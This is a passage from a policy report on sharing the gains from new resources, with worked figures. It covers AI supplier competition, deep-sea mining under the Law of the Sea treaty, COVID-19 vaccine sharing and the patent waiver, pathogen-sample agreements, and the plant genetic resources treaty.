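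Such threats are weaker when two suppliers compete, because the customer can switch to the other. Competition also improves the first offer, as in the example where the fear of losing a buyer raised the acceptable risk from 12.5% to 20%. The American export order aims to displace adversaries' AI, and China courts regional organizations by offering training places. Wiaterek and Snoeij compare this contest to rivalry through foreign aid. They warn that choosing between the two sides puts more pressure on poorer countries, which have few other options because middle powers supply far less AI than aid.

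A country gains from the contest between the United States and China only if both want something from it. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest India as an example. It is the largest market open to the big technology companies and OpenAI's second largest, so it could ask for access to the best models and the means to develop its own, and perhaps press for better terms for other countries. Malawi has no comparable market, but it has a vote in the UN and could bargain together with its neighbours.

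The best time for a government to bargain is before its first data centre opens. After that, switching to the other supplier means replacing equipment and retraining staff, and the offers are likely to get worse. Running open-weight models on its own machines protects a government somewhat, but it will still need a supplier for replacement chips.

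## Deep-sea mining: sharing profits that do not exist yet

In 1982 governments agreed on how to share the profits of deep-sea mining, an industry that did not yet exist. The Windfall Clause would similarly bind an AI company before it became rich. Mining companies would collect nodules, potato-like lumps on the ocean floor that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. No company has yet mined them commercially, so 44 years later there is still no profit to share.

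### The common heritage

More than 150 countries spent over a decade negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Part XI of the treaty (United Nations, 1982) declares the seabed beyond every country's jurisdiction, and its minerals, "the common heritage of mankind". No state or company may own any part of this seabed. All rights in the minerals belong to mankind as a whole, and members may not recognise claims made outside the treaty's rules. Financial benefits must be shared equitably among all countries, with particular attention to developing ones.

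The International Seabed Authority acts on behalf of mankind, and every party to the convention is a member. A company that wants to mine needs a contract with the Authority and sponsorship from a member state. The company must apply for an area large enough for two mines and divide it into halves of equal estimated value. The Authority then reserves one half for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. Because the applicant doesn't know which half it will keep, it has reason to divide the area fairly.

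The members also promised to pay for the Enterprise's first mine. They would lend half the money interest-free and guarantee loans for the other half, each in proportion to its share of the UN budget. For a mine costing $1 billion, a state with a 25% share, which the United States had at the time, would have lent about $125 million and guaranteed another $125 million. Most of Part XI concerned future profits, but this promise would have cost governments money before anyone sold any nickel.

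#### What a private miner would owe

A private miner would pay $1 million a year from the day its contract began. Within a year of starting production, it would choose between two ways of paying more. One was a charge of 5% of the value of its metal for ten years and 12% after that. The other was a smaller charge, initially 2%, plus a percentage of its mining profit, with that percentage rising as its return on investment rose.

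Suppose a company has invested $800 million in the mining stage and sells $1 billion of metal in an early year.

| Profit from mining | Return | Charge only | Smaller charge plus profit share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 5% | $50 million | $20m + $14m = $34 million |
| $160 million | 20% | $50 million | $20m + $62m = $82 million |

The profit share is 35% of profit up to a 10% return and 42.5% of profit between a 10% and a 20% return. In later years the top rate would have reached 70%. A cautious company could choose the second option to protect itself against bad years.

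#### Limits on production

Developing countries that mined nickel on land feared that seabed mining would lower prices. The treaty therefore capped seabed nickel production for up to 25 years. The cap equalled all the growth in world nickel demand over the five years before mining began, plus 60% of the growth after that.

If demand had started at 1 million tonnes and grown by 3% a year, the cap in the fifth year of mining would have been about 270,000 tonnes. Of this, 38,000 tonnes were reserved for the Enterprise, and no single operator could exceed 46,500, so the cap would have left room for almost five private mines of the largest size. The cap would have limited the revenue available for sharing, because the Authority earned money only when somebody mined.

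#### Compulsory transfer of technology

Every contract would require the miner to sell its technology to the Enterprise whenever the Authority asked. This would cover equipment, manuals, designs, training and the legal right to use them. If the technology belonged to another firm, the miner would have to get that firm's written promise to sell it too, or stop using it. The duty would end ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

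The obligation to transfer technology was narrower than its reputation suggests. The Enterprise had to pay a fair commercial price, and could use the rule only if it could not find equivalent technology on the open market. Arbitrators could settle price disputes. But a mining company had reason to object even at a fair price, because the buyer would be a competitor with interest-free loans, which the Assembly would exempt from payments to the Authority for up to ten years.

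### Why the United States stayed out

In January 1982 Reagan listed his administration's conditions for supporting the treaty. Each country's role in decisions had to reflect its interests and financial contribution, no amendment could bind the United States without the Senate's consent, and the treaty could not compel the transfer of private technology. The conference adopted the convention on 30 April over American objections, and on 9 July Reagan announced that the United States would not sign (Reagan Library, 1982).

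His worry about amendments was well founded. Fifteen years after mining began, a conference would review the system. If it reached no agreement within five years, three-quarters of the members could adopt changes. Once three-quarters had ratified them, the changes would bind every member, including those that had rejected them.

Some opponents cared more about the precedent the treaty would set than about nickel, and lower fees could not have met their objections. Bandow (1982), a former US deputy representative at the conference, warned in a letter that the treaty would influence other economic negotiations and make redistribution between countries permanent. The Heritage Foundation argued in *The Law of the Sea Treaty* that resources should belong to those who take the risk of finding them.

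Other industrial countries had similar complaints. In December 1982 a British minister told Parliament that the treaty's rules on seabed mining and technology transfer were unacceptable, but that its parts on navigation and pollution were helpful (Hansard, 1982). He added that some provisions restated existing law. This overlap weakened the treaty as a package, because a country could rely on existing navigation rights without accepting Part XI.

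The mining states made their own arrangements. A 1980 American law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, already let US companies apply for licences in international waters while the treaty talks continued. In September 1982 the United States, Britain, France and West Germany agreed on a way to resolve overlapping claims. In 1984 they joined Belgium, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands in agreeing not to license areas that another member had already licensed. The United States issued four exploration licences that year.

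Each government in this small group gained something for its own companies and gave up very little. The arrangement worked like the club goods described earlier, except that most countries did not accept that the club had a right to the seabed.

### What governments gave up in 1994

By 1990 the convention was on course to take effect without the countries that had the money and technology for mining. The UN Secretary-General held informal talks from 1990 to 1994, and the General Assembly adopted the resulting deal to bring everyone in. The United Nations' *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) overrides the convention wherever the two conflict.

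| Subject | 1982 convention | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The Enterprise | Members finance its first mine | No duty to finance any mine; it must begin through joint ventures and meet the same obligations as other miners |
| Technology | Compulsory sale on commercial terms | Purchase on the open market or through joint ventures; states promise to cooperate |
| Production | Cap on seabed nickel | No cap; trade rules limit subsidies |
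| Payments | Rates fixed in the treaty; $1 million a year from the start of a contract | Rates to be set later, in line with mining on land; annual fee only once production begins |
| Voting in the Council | Two-thirds, three-quarters or consensus, depending on the subject | Two-thirds, and no chamber may have a majority against |
| Changing the system | Three-quarters of members can eventually impose changes | No special review conference; amendments first need the Council's approval |
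| Harm to land-based producers | Compensation or other assistance | Assistance only from surplus miners' payments and voluntary gifts |

The chambers gave the technology holders a strong defence. The Council has 36 members. Four of them, drawn from the eight countries that have invested most in seabed mining, form one chamber, and any three of those four can block a decision. Four large consumers of the metals form another chamber, and the 1994 text offers one of its seats to the country that had the largest economy when the convention took effect, the United States.

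Approving a mine also became much easier than stopping one. If the Authority's expert commission recommends a plan, the Council can reject it only with a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in every chamber. If the Council makes no decision within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan is approved.

Developing countries kept the principle of common heritage, the reserved areas and the promise of equitable sharing, but lost most of the provisions that would have required payments by a fixed date or made companies hand over something valuable.

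The concessions persuaded almost every industrial country to join. Germany joined in 1994, Japan, France and China in 1996, and Britain and Russia in 1997. Any country that ratified the convention after the 1994 deal automatically accepted the deal's terms. By 2026 the parties were 171 countries and the European Union, according to Alberts and Alegría's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*.

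The United States signed the Agreement in 1994, but the Senate has never voted on it. Supporters of the treaty say that Reagan's objections concerned seabed mining and that the Agreement met them. The Heritage Foundation's *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty* argues that his objections went further. On technology and funding, at least, the 1994 text gave the United States almost exactly what it had asked for, but the country still has not joined.

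### No revenue and no agreed royalty

The Authority has approved 32 exploration contracts since 2001, and one contractor later gave up its contract. No company has applied to it for permission to mine commercially. Contractors have paid application fees, but the Authority has had no mining revenue to distribute.

The Authority's members still haven't agreed on the rules for mining to start. Under the 1994 Agreement, a country whose company wants to mine can ask the Council to finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses that deadline, it must still consider the company's application. Nauru, which sponsors a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, made such a request in 2021. The deadline passed in 2023, and the Authority's annual meeting in 2026 again ended without a mining code, as dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026) reported. The members also postponed a long-overdue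 review of whether the Authority serves all of humanity.

Much of the resistance to mining is now environmental. Alberts and Alegría count 46 countries that want to halt or slow the industry because of possible damage to the deep sea and gaps in the science and the rules. These governments may prefer no mining at all, which would leave no profit to share.

The members also disagree about money. One option before them would charge 2% of the metal's value at first and 6% later, and African governments have argued that such rates return far too little. The US government set similar rates when it auctioned seabed leases in its own waters off American Samoa in November 2026. The royalty there is 2% for five years and 5% afterwards, according to Van Dyke's *American Samoa, Wetstone, and the Beginning of a Brand New Industry*.

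For a mine that sells $1 billion of metal a year, the difference looks like this:

| Terms | Early years | Later years | Later payment, split equally among 171 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 convention, charge only | $50 million | $120 million | $702,000 each |
| Option before the Authority | $20 million | $60 million | $351,000 each |
| American Samoa lease | $20 million | $50 million | Not shared |

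Even the 1982 rate would have produced a small sum for each country, and the Authority would first deduct its running costs. Ten such mines would yield about $7 million a year per country at that rate. That would matter to a small island state but make little difference to Indonesia's budget. Giving the money only to the poorest countries would make it more useful, but members would have to agree on who qualified.

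### American permits for international waters

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up seabed mining, including in international waters. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the 1980 licensing system, changed its rules in January 2026 to let a company apply at the same time to explore and to mine. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied the next day for an area of about 65,000 square kilometres, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). Parts of that area overlap areas where the group's subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga already hold contracts from the Authority.

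At least seven companies had filed about a dozen applications with the United States by late 2026. In the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule-rich stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico, companies have requested or received areas from the United States that are together about half as large as the 1.23 million square kilometres under the Authority's contracts. Some applications cover areas the Authority has reserved for developing countries. If the United States approves those, poorer countries could lose both the royalties and the mine sites that the 1982 treaty set aside for them.

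NOAA holds that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, which any country may exercise with reasonable regard for others. The Authority and the European Commission dispute this. The United States never accepted Part XI, so an American permit creates no duty to pay the Authority.

None of these applicants had permission to mine by late November 2026. NOAA had certified one exploration application, meaning it found the company's plans and finances adequate. Conservation groups sued over that decision in September. NOAA expected to decide by mid-December whether to certify The Metals Company's combined application, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Certification would lead to an environmental review and another round of public comment. Van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within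 Two Months*, a blog post that strongly favours the industry, reports that a NOAA official nevertheless promised the first commercial permit within 12 months.

The Authority can fine its members' companies or cancel their contracts. A special chamber of the law of the sea tribunal hears disputes, and its judgments are enforceable in every member state. But in the first contentious case to reach that chamber, two contractors, NORI and TOML, sued the Authority, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). Both belong to The Metals Company.

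The strongest tool against the United States is the treaty members' duty not to recognise claims to minerals taken outside the treaty. It could have some force, because nodules are worth little until a plant separates the metals, and a plant in a member state might have to refuse the cargo. The Metals Company was still looking for overseas plants or planning new American ones, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026). If the company can process and sell everything in the United States, the threat largely disappears.

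### Did the treaty stop the mining, or did prices?

Deep-sea mining might have stalled under any rules, so Part XI may not explain the lack of shared revenue. Mining companies became interested when they expected metals to grow scarce and expensive. But nickel prices fell in the early 1980s, and mines on land could supply the market more cheaply than ships working several kilometres above the ore.

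The American licences offer a rough test of whether the international rules held back mining. From 1984 their holders could explore without the Enterprise, the production cap or any duty to sell technology, but none went on to mine. The holders gave up two of the four licences in the 1990s, and the defence company Lockheed Martin still holds the other two. The 1994 Agreement removed most of the same burdens for everyone else, and commercial mining still did not follow. The Agreement refers to the "prolonged delay in commercial deep seabed mining" and lets contractors extend their exploration contracts when economic conditions don't justify production.

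The test is imperfect, because a bank might refuse to finance an American claim that most countries rejected. Since 1994, unfinished rules and environmental opposition have also held companies back. Still, a very profitable mine would probably have attracted an application somewhere in four decades. Low prices and high costs explain the missing revenue better than Part XI does. Part XI better explains why the United States refused to join and why the other members rewrote the deal.

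### What agreeing early could not do

In 1982, the profits from deep-sea mining were still uncertain, but governments already had a good idea of who would have to pay. The companies with the money and technology came from a small group of countries, so those countries were being asked to pay for a system that others would control. Agreeing before profits exist should make sharing easier because nobody yet knows who will have to pay, and the 1982 talks came too late to have that advantage.

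A miner might still accept the Authority's terms because they come with a title that almost every country recognises. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company has an 80% chance of financing its mine with such a title and a 50% chance with only a national licence. It should prefer the Authority's contract as long as the Authority takes less than 37.5% of the profit, since 0.8 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.5. If strong government backing for the national licence then raises the chance of finance under it to 78%, the most the company would give up falls to 2.5%. A powerful state can therefore greatly weaken a sharing agreement without breaking any promise of its own.

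The long wait for profits also gave the countries likely to pay time to renegotiate the terms. They did so in 1994, before the Authority had collected any royalties. The United States later turned to issuing its own mining permits, once it came to see seabed metals as a way to depend less on China. Agreeing early did achieve something, since 171 countries, including several that once set up a rival system, still accept that the minerals belong to everyone.

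The Moon Agreement of 1979 applied the same principle to space but required much less of its members, who did not have to finance a company or hand over technology. It declares the Moon's natural resources the common heritage of mankind, but postpones the rules for sharing them until mining is about to become feasible. Even so, fewer than 20 countries have joined. The United States, Russia and China, the only countries that have launched people into orbit on their own rockets, have not. Since 2020 the United States has instead gathered signatures for the Artemis Accords, which treat the extraction of space resources as compatible with the ban on claiming territory in space and contain no duty to share the proceeds.

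## COVID-19 vaccines and virus samples

Unlike deep-sea mining, which has never produced any profit to share, COVID-19 vaccines existed within a year of the virus, and every government wanted them at the same time. Rich countries also had a self-interested reason to share them, because outbreaks abroad could produce new variants that spread back to them. Yet African campaigners point out that their continent received less than 3% of the global vaccine supply despite having about 17% of the world's people, according to Capital FM's *African Groups Warn Open Pathogen Access Route Could Undercut Benefit-Sharing* (2026).

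### A buyer for every country

The World Health Organization (WHO), Gavi and the vaccine research funder CEPI launched COVAX in April 2020 to prevent this. It would order vaccines for all its members together, before anyone knew which would work. Gavi called it "the only true global solution", according to a critical briefing by the medical charity Doctors Without Borders (MSF, 2021).

Donors would pay for poorer countries' doses, and those countries would also get the bargaining power of a very large customer. Richer countries would pay for their own doses and get insurance against ordering a vaccine that failed. If each experimental vaccine had a 30% chance of success, a pool that ordered nine would have a 96% chance that at least one worked (1 − 0.7⁹), compared with 30% for a country that ordered only one.

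The insurance was worth much less to a country that could afford several contracts of its own. Six separate orders would give it an 88% chance of getting at least one vaccine that worked, and it would not have to share the doses.

On paper, COVAX succeeded. It had 193 participants and more than $12 billion for the poorest countries, according to *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (Cooper, Jain and colleagues, 2023), an independent evaluation that Gavi commissioned.

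COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion vaccine doses by the end of 2021. Almost nine months into the year, it had delivered 217 million, or 11% of its target, according to Verdict (2021). By mid-November it had reached about a quarter of the target, according to RNZ's *Covax scheme well off-target for delivering 2 billion Covid vaccines* (2021), and it ended the year just short of 1 billion. By Gavi's count, it had delivered nearly 1.9 billion by the end of 2022.

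COVAX still supplied 79% of all the vaccines that low-income members received in 2021. The first doses reached them within weeks of the start of rich countries' campaigns, whereas new vaccines had typically taken years to arrive. But most of the year's deliveries came in its last few months, and Cooper and colleagues write that the earlier gap in supply had "dire consequences" for vaccination campaigns.

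### Why the doses came late

Early buying by rich governments did much of the damage to COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines. A country that produces $2 trillion a year and loses 5% of it to the pandemic is losing about $270 million a day. An extra 120 million doses at $20 each would cost it $2.4 billion, so the order pays for itself if it ends the crisis nine days sooner. A finance minister with those numbers will order from every manufacturer, even if that means buying far more doses than the population needs. COVAX's designers knew that rich countries would also buy for themselves, but Cooper and colleagues find that the designers did not foresee how much or how aggressively.

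India then stopped exporting vaccines as its own epidemic worsened in the spring of 2021. The Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, was COVAX's most important supplier for poorer countries. Gavi and the Gates Foundation had paid to expand its factories for COVAX. The contract was with the company, but the Indian government controlled exports, and some of the extra output went to Indians instead.

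The evidence that late funding caused the delay is weaker. Donor governments needed months to approve their contributions, so in 2020 COVAX lacked the money to sign large orders while rich countries were already signing theirs. Borrowing against future aid, as Gavi does with its vaccine bonds, is one remedy for such delays. But Cooper and colleagues could not establish that the lack of cash slowed the deals much, or that earlier deals would have brought earlier deliveries. According to a summary of the evaluation by Gavi, some manufacturers may also have given COVAX's orders lower priority.

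Donations from countries with surplus doses filled part of the gap and made up about 60% of COVAX's deliveries in 2021. The doses often arrived with little warning and close to their expiry date. Some recipient countries sent doses back or threw them away, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How Covax failed on its promise to vaccinate the world* (2021).

Governments that bought their own vaccines to get doses sooner broke no rule, because COVAX had no power over its members' purchases. Gavi chose not to criticise them loudly, partly because it needed them as donors.

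### The patent waiver

Any number of factories can use the same vaccine recipe, whereas doses run out. On 2 October 2020 India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization (WTO) to let its members suspend protection of patents, copyright, industrial designs and trade secrets for products used to fight COVID-19 until most of the world was immune. More than 60 countries eventually sponsored the proposal.

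WTO rules already let a government license a local factory to copy a patented medicine without the patent owner's consent, as long as the owner was paid. The factory had to sell mainly at home, which did not help countries without factories. A special procedure allowed exports, but only Canada and Rwanda had ever completed it, for HIV drugs. In 2021 Bolivia tried to use it to buy COVID-19 vaccines from a small Canadian company, but Canada never authorised the production.

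The drug companies, the European Union, Britain and Switzerland opposed the waiver. They argued that patents were not holding back production. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, wrote in May 2021 that his company's vaccine needed 280 materials and components from 19 countries, and that new producers with little experience would compete for the same scarce inputs. Opponents also cited AstraZeneca's voluntary licence to the Serum Institute as proof that the existing system worked. They warned that investors would not fund vaccines for the next pandemic if governments cancelled patents in this one.

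Supporters replied that voluntary licences let the companies decide who could make the vaccines, and that neither Pfizer nor Moderna had licensed an independent manufacturer in a poorer country to make its vaccine from start to finish. They also saw less danger to future investment, because governments had funded much of the research and ordered doses in advance. Pfizer sold about $37 billion of its vaccine in 2021.

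In October 2020 Moderna promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, which partly tested the vaccine companies' argument that freedom from patents would not produce many doses in 2021. No copy of its vaccine reached the market, so the companies were right about that. But in early 2022 Afrigen, a South African company working with WHO, made a small laboratory batch from published information, without Moderna's help. Capable manufacturers could therefore work out the missing knowledge, and might have done so sooner if Moderna had taught them. A waiver would not have required Moderna to do this, because suspending trade-secret law only stops a company from suing over secrets that have already been disclosed.

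The United States changed sides in May 2021 and backed a waiver for vaccines only. The WTO decides by consensus, so the remaining opponents could still block it, and talks went on for another year. The decision of 17 June 2022 was much narrower than the proposal:

| | Proposal of October 2020 | Decision of June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Vaccines, tests, treatments and equipment | Vaccines |
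| Rights | Patents, copyright, designs, trade secrets | Patents |
| Who could use it | All members | Developing countries; those able to make vaccines were encouraged to opt out |
| Duration | Until most people were immune | Five years |

The main practical effect of the World Trade Organization's 2022 decision on COVID-19 vaccine patents was to remove the limit on exports from factories with a compulsory licence. Members gave themselves six months to decide whether to add tests and treatments, but never agreed to.

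No country appears to have notified the WTO that it has used the decision, which expires in June 2027. By the time it passed, the world had more vaccine than it could use. The Serum Institute had stopped making its COVID-19 vaccine in December 2021 for lack of orders, and Aspen, a South African company with a licence to package and sell Johnson & Johnson's vaccine across Africa, had received no orders by May 2022. The lack of use is therefore weak evidence of what a broad waiver would have done in 2020. Such a waiver might have helped mainly as a threat, since a company has more reason to license its vaccine when others could legally copy it.

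### What Indonesia withheld

Poorer countries had already secured a better deal over influenza. Since 1952, laboratories around the world had sent flu samples to a WHO network, which had given vaccine makers the viruses they needed, all free of charge.

In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1, a bird flu that was killing more people there than in any other country. It had learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without its permission, and it expected to be unable to afford or even obtain the vaccine in a pandemic. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, argued that the virus belonged to Indonesia.

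Many health officials in other countries were angry, because without fresh samples they could not tell whether the virus was becoming able to spread between people. Indonesians would also have suffered most if it did. But WHO's members opened negotiations within months, and in May 2011 they adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework.

A manufacturer that wants physical samples of a potentially pandemic flu virus from the network must first sign a contract with WHO. A vaccine maker chooses at least two commitments from a list. It can promise to donate at least 10% of its output in a pandemic, reserve at least 10% for WHO at an affordable price, supply antiviral drugs, or license manufacturers in developing countries. These contracts bind the companies, although the framework is a resolution that does not legally bind governments.

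Makers of flu vaccines, drugs and tests that use the network also pay half of its running costs, or about $28 million a year of a total that WHO put at about $56.5 million. A formula sets each company's share, taking account of its sales. Most of the companies' money pays for laboratories and planning in countries with weak health systems.

This costs the companies little. If their flu products earned $5 billion a year, the payment would be less than 0.6% of that. The promised doses cost nothing until a pandemic happens. Competitors accept similar terms, so signing does not put a company at a disadvantage. Above all, companies cannot easily do without the network, which recommends strains for the ordinary flu vaccine twice a year and supplies the viruses to make it. A company that broke its promise in a pandemic would need the network's laboratories again the following season.

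No flu pandemic has tested the framework's promises, because the last one came in 2009, two years before the framework. In that pandemic, WHO distributed only 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, mostly after the worst had passed. Australia also required its national manufacturer to supply Australians before exporting to the United States. A contract with WHO could not have prevented this, just as COVAX's contract did not stop India from restricting vaccine exports.

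### The missing annex to the Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members extended the idea to other diseases in the Pandemic Agreement of May 2025. Developing countries won a guaranteed share of production, which was one of their main demands according to Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025), a Geneva research publication. Under Article 12, in the text published by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), each participating manufacturer will give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its output as it is produced in a pandemic emergency. Manufacturers must donate at least half of that, or 10% of output. WHO can buy the rest at affordable prices, and would distribute all of it according to health risk and need.

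People around the world received about 9.25 billion COVID-19 doses in 2021. A fifth of that, 1.85 billion, is close to COVAX's target, and WHO would have received it steadily through the year. But by October 2021, COVAX had supplied only 5% of the doses given worldwide, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism.

The promise would cost a company far more than the influenza contribution does. A firm that made 1 billion doses and could sell them all at $20 each would earn $20 billion. If it donated 100 million and sold another 100 million to WHO at $7 each, it would earn $16.7 billion, or 16.5% less.

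Governments agreed on the percentage but postponed the rules on who must sign and when, which will go in an annex. The agreement cannot open for signature until the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopts the annex. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*.

#### Sign before or after

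Developing countries want companies to sign contracts before they see a pathogen's genetic data. According to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder 2026), more than 80 states proposed draft standard contracts for this purpose in December 2025. The African governments have since proposed a "federated" system in which countries and regional centres keep the samples and data. Before using the samples or data, a manufacturer would have to accept the country's or region's terms of access and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO.

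The EU prefers a "hybrid" system built on existing laboratories and databases, with different routes for different users. It and other industrialised countries warn that requiring everyone to sign contracts from the earliest stage of research would slow science, burden small companies and encourage people to avoid the system. In KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo'* (2026), Amber Sholz of the Leibniz Institute gives the example of a researcher studying how a new virus enters human cells, who must combine the virus's genetic data with data on human proteins and finds this harder when the viral data is restricted.

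The two models have moved closer than the speeches suggest. By July 2026, both included legally binding contracts and a WHO network of laboratories. But in September the EU still opposed standard contracts for manufacturers, and its chief negotiator criticised a "transactional approach", as Cullinan reported in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (2026). Indonesia, now speaking for a group of developing countries, replied that it is not unusual to want to know what each side has committed to.

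#### Smaller outbreaks and other open points

The 20% share applies only in a "pandemic emergency", WHO's highest level of alert. The outbreaks that African countries face, such as Ebola and mpox, usually reach only the level below. Capital FM quotes the campaigner Aggrey Aluso complaining that Europe and the United States hold stockpiles of mpox vaccine while Africa, where the disease is endemic, has none. *WHO's pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*, in Hindustan Times, reports that in May 2026 negotiators had still not agreed on set-asides at that lower level, production licences or payments tied to revenue. A draft note in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) indicates that they may also leave influenza out of the annex. This is presumably because influenza already has its own framework.

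The argument over the patent waiver continued in these negotiations. Technology transfer was the last point in dispute before the 2025 text was complete. Governments settled it by promoting transfer "as mutually agreed", so companies can still refuse. The agreement also reaffirms countries' existing right to issue compulsory licences.

The text also does not forbid the export halts that hurt COVAX. Governments recognise that emergency trade measures should be "targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary", but India could have described its own halt in similar terms. A company might agree to share 20% of its doses, and its government might then block their export.

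In May 2026, the Assembly gave negotiators another year. Their ninth meeting ended on 13 November with what they called significant progress, and they will meet again in January, February and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). They aim to finish by the Assembly of May 2027.

### What holders of a virus can refuse

Countries waiting for COVID-19 vaccines in 2021 could offer money, but manufacturers already had more orders than they could fill, so Pfizer would have lost nothing if Malawi had walked away. By contrast, Indonesia in 2007 had flu virus samples that laboratories and vaccine makers needed and could not get elsewhere, because flu strains differ from place to place and a vaccine works best against the strain that is spreading.

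Most pathogens give their holders less power than that. Chinese scientists posted the genome of the COVID-19 virus to a public database in early January 2020, before most governments had noticed the disease, so vaccine makers could start work without a sample. Within months almost every country had the virus.

Where several countries hold a virus, each can undercut the others by sharing it without conditions. If 12 countries hold it and each has an independent 20% chance of doing so, a company has a 93% chance of getting it without conditions (1 − 0.8¹²). If each country's chance were only 5%, the company's would still be 46%. Suppliers therefore face the same free-riding problem as donors, which they address through a common contract under WHO.

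The United States is weakening that common position. It has left WHO and is signing deals with individual countries, in some cases offering health aid in exchange for pathogen data. A health ministry that needs money for clinics this year has good reason to accept, but each deal makes it easier for companies to avoid WHO's terms.

James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, a non-profit that works on access to medicines, concludes that withholding is unreliable. His *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026) adds that tracing which company used which sequence may be technically impractical. Pakistan's negotiators answer that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). That is a fair reply for a company that wants fresh samples and a clear legal title for years, but a weaker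 one for a company that needs a single sequence in an emergency.

A government that withholds samples during an outbreak also delays the vaccine its own people are waiting for, so a threat to withhold them is most believable before an outbreak starts. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, therefore wants the contracts signed when companies get access. If WHO has to pursue a company for a contract five years later, she told KBIA, the company "can just say no".

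Love would leave the data open, and governments could refuse to authorise a vaccine until its manufacturer agreed to share it. This condition would apply however the company had obtained the sequence, and it would spare researchers the paperwork. But a company loses little money by giving up a small market, and a small country that carried out the threat would deny its own people a working vaccine. The EU would have far more leverage, because no large vaccine maker could afford to lose the EU market.

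## Payments for genetic data: the plant treaty and the Cali Fund

Governments have the same argument about the genes of plants, animals and microbes as about viruses, but here much of the useful data is already public. Two schemes each have a common fund that companies using this material are asked to pay into. A treaty adopted in 2001 covers seeds of major food crops, and the Cali Fund, which opened in February 2025, covers published genetic data from almost any organism except humans.

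### Why countries ask for payment

A government that protects a rainforest gives up income from timber and farmland. If a drug company develops a medicine from one of the forest's plants, the company keeps the revenue. The Convention on Biological Diversity, in force since 1993, therefore requires users to share the benefits with the countries and communities that conserve the species. Since 2014, its Nagoya Protocol has also required collectors to get permission for physical samples and agree on terms. In Common Dreams' *Global Summit Ends Without Securing Finance Commitments Needed to Protect Biodiversity* (2026), Vishaish Uppal of WWF-India complains that companies still aren't sharing benefits almost 35 years after the convention.

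Permits give a country some bargaining power as long as a company needs the plant itself. Ecuador, for example, can refuse a collector who won't promise a share of future sales. But once a laboratory has put the plant's DNA sequence online, a company in another country can use it without Ecuador's permission.

The main public genetic sequence databases, in the United States, Europe and Japan, record 34 million downloads a year, and users can remain anonymous. Only 16% of the sequences are labelled with a country of origin, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026). Kalpavriksh (2025), an Indian environmental group, points out that without a known origin it is hard to identify which community should give consent or receive payment.

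Governments could restrict access to genetic databases, but that would hurt researchers everywhere, including those in poorer countries. They could instead leave the data open and collect money from companies that profit from it.

### The shared seed pool

The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture created a common pool of seeds in 2004. One modern wheat variety can have ancestors from dozens of countries, so a separate contract with each country would be impractical. Members agreed instead to share samples of 64 food and forage crops, including wheat, rice and maize, under one standard contract. Breeders have since received millions of samples.

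Under the contract, a breeder owes money only if it sells a new variety that contains material from the pool and stops others from using that variety for research and breeding. It must then pay 0.77% of the variety's sales to the treaty's Benefit-sharing Fund, which supports farmers in developing countries, or it can choose to pay 0.5% of all its sales of that crop.

Suppose a company sells $100 million of wheat seed a year, of which $10 million comes from one variety bred from a pool sample.

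| What the company does | Payment per year |
|---|---|
| Patents the variety and pays on that variety | $77,000 |
| Pays the lower rate on all its wheat seed | $500,000 |
| Protects the variety with plant breeders' rights | Nothing compulsory |

Breeders' rights give weaker protection than a patent. They stop competitors from selling a variety but let them breed from it, so a company can keep its sales monopoly and owe nothing under the treaty. European breeders normally use them anyway, because European law doesn't allow patents on plant varieties as such. The treaty's members partly intended this exemption from payment, since other breeders benefit from a variety they can breed from, but it brings in no money for farmers.

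A company can also avoid the contract by breeding from seeds it already owns or getting similar material from a supplier outside the pool. Or it can find a useful gene in a sequence database and edit that gene into its own plants without receiving a seed. Members disagree about whether it then owes anything.

Even a company that triggers the payment won't owe it for years, because breeding a new variety often takes a decade. The first payment of this kind came in 2018, when the Dutch vegetable-seed company Nunhems paid $119,083, which at 0.77% corresponds to about $15.5 million of sales. Governments have provided most of the fund's money. Norway, for example, pledged a yearly contribution equal to 0.1% of the value of seed sold in the country.

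#### The attempt at reform

Members have been negotiating a reform since 2013. Its central idea is a subscription: a seed company would pay a small share of its total seed sales every year for access to the whole pool. The company would pay from the first year, and nobody would have to trace which sample went into which variety. In return, countries would add more crops to the pool.

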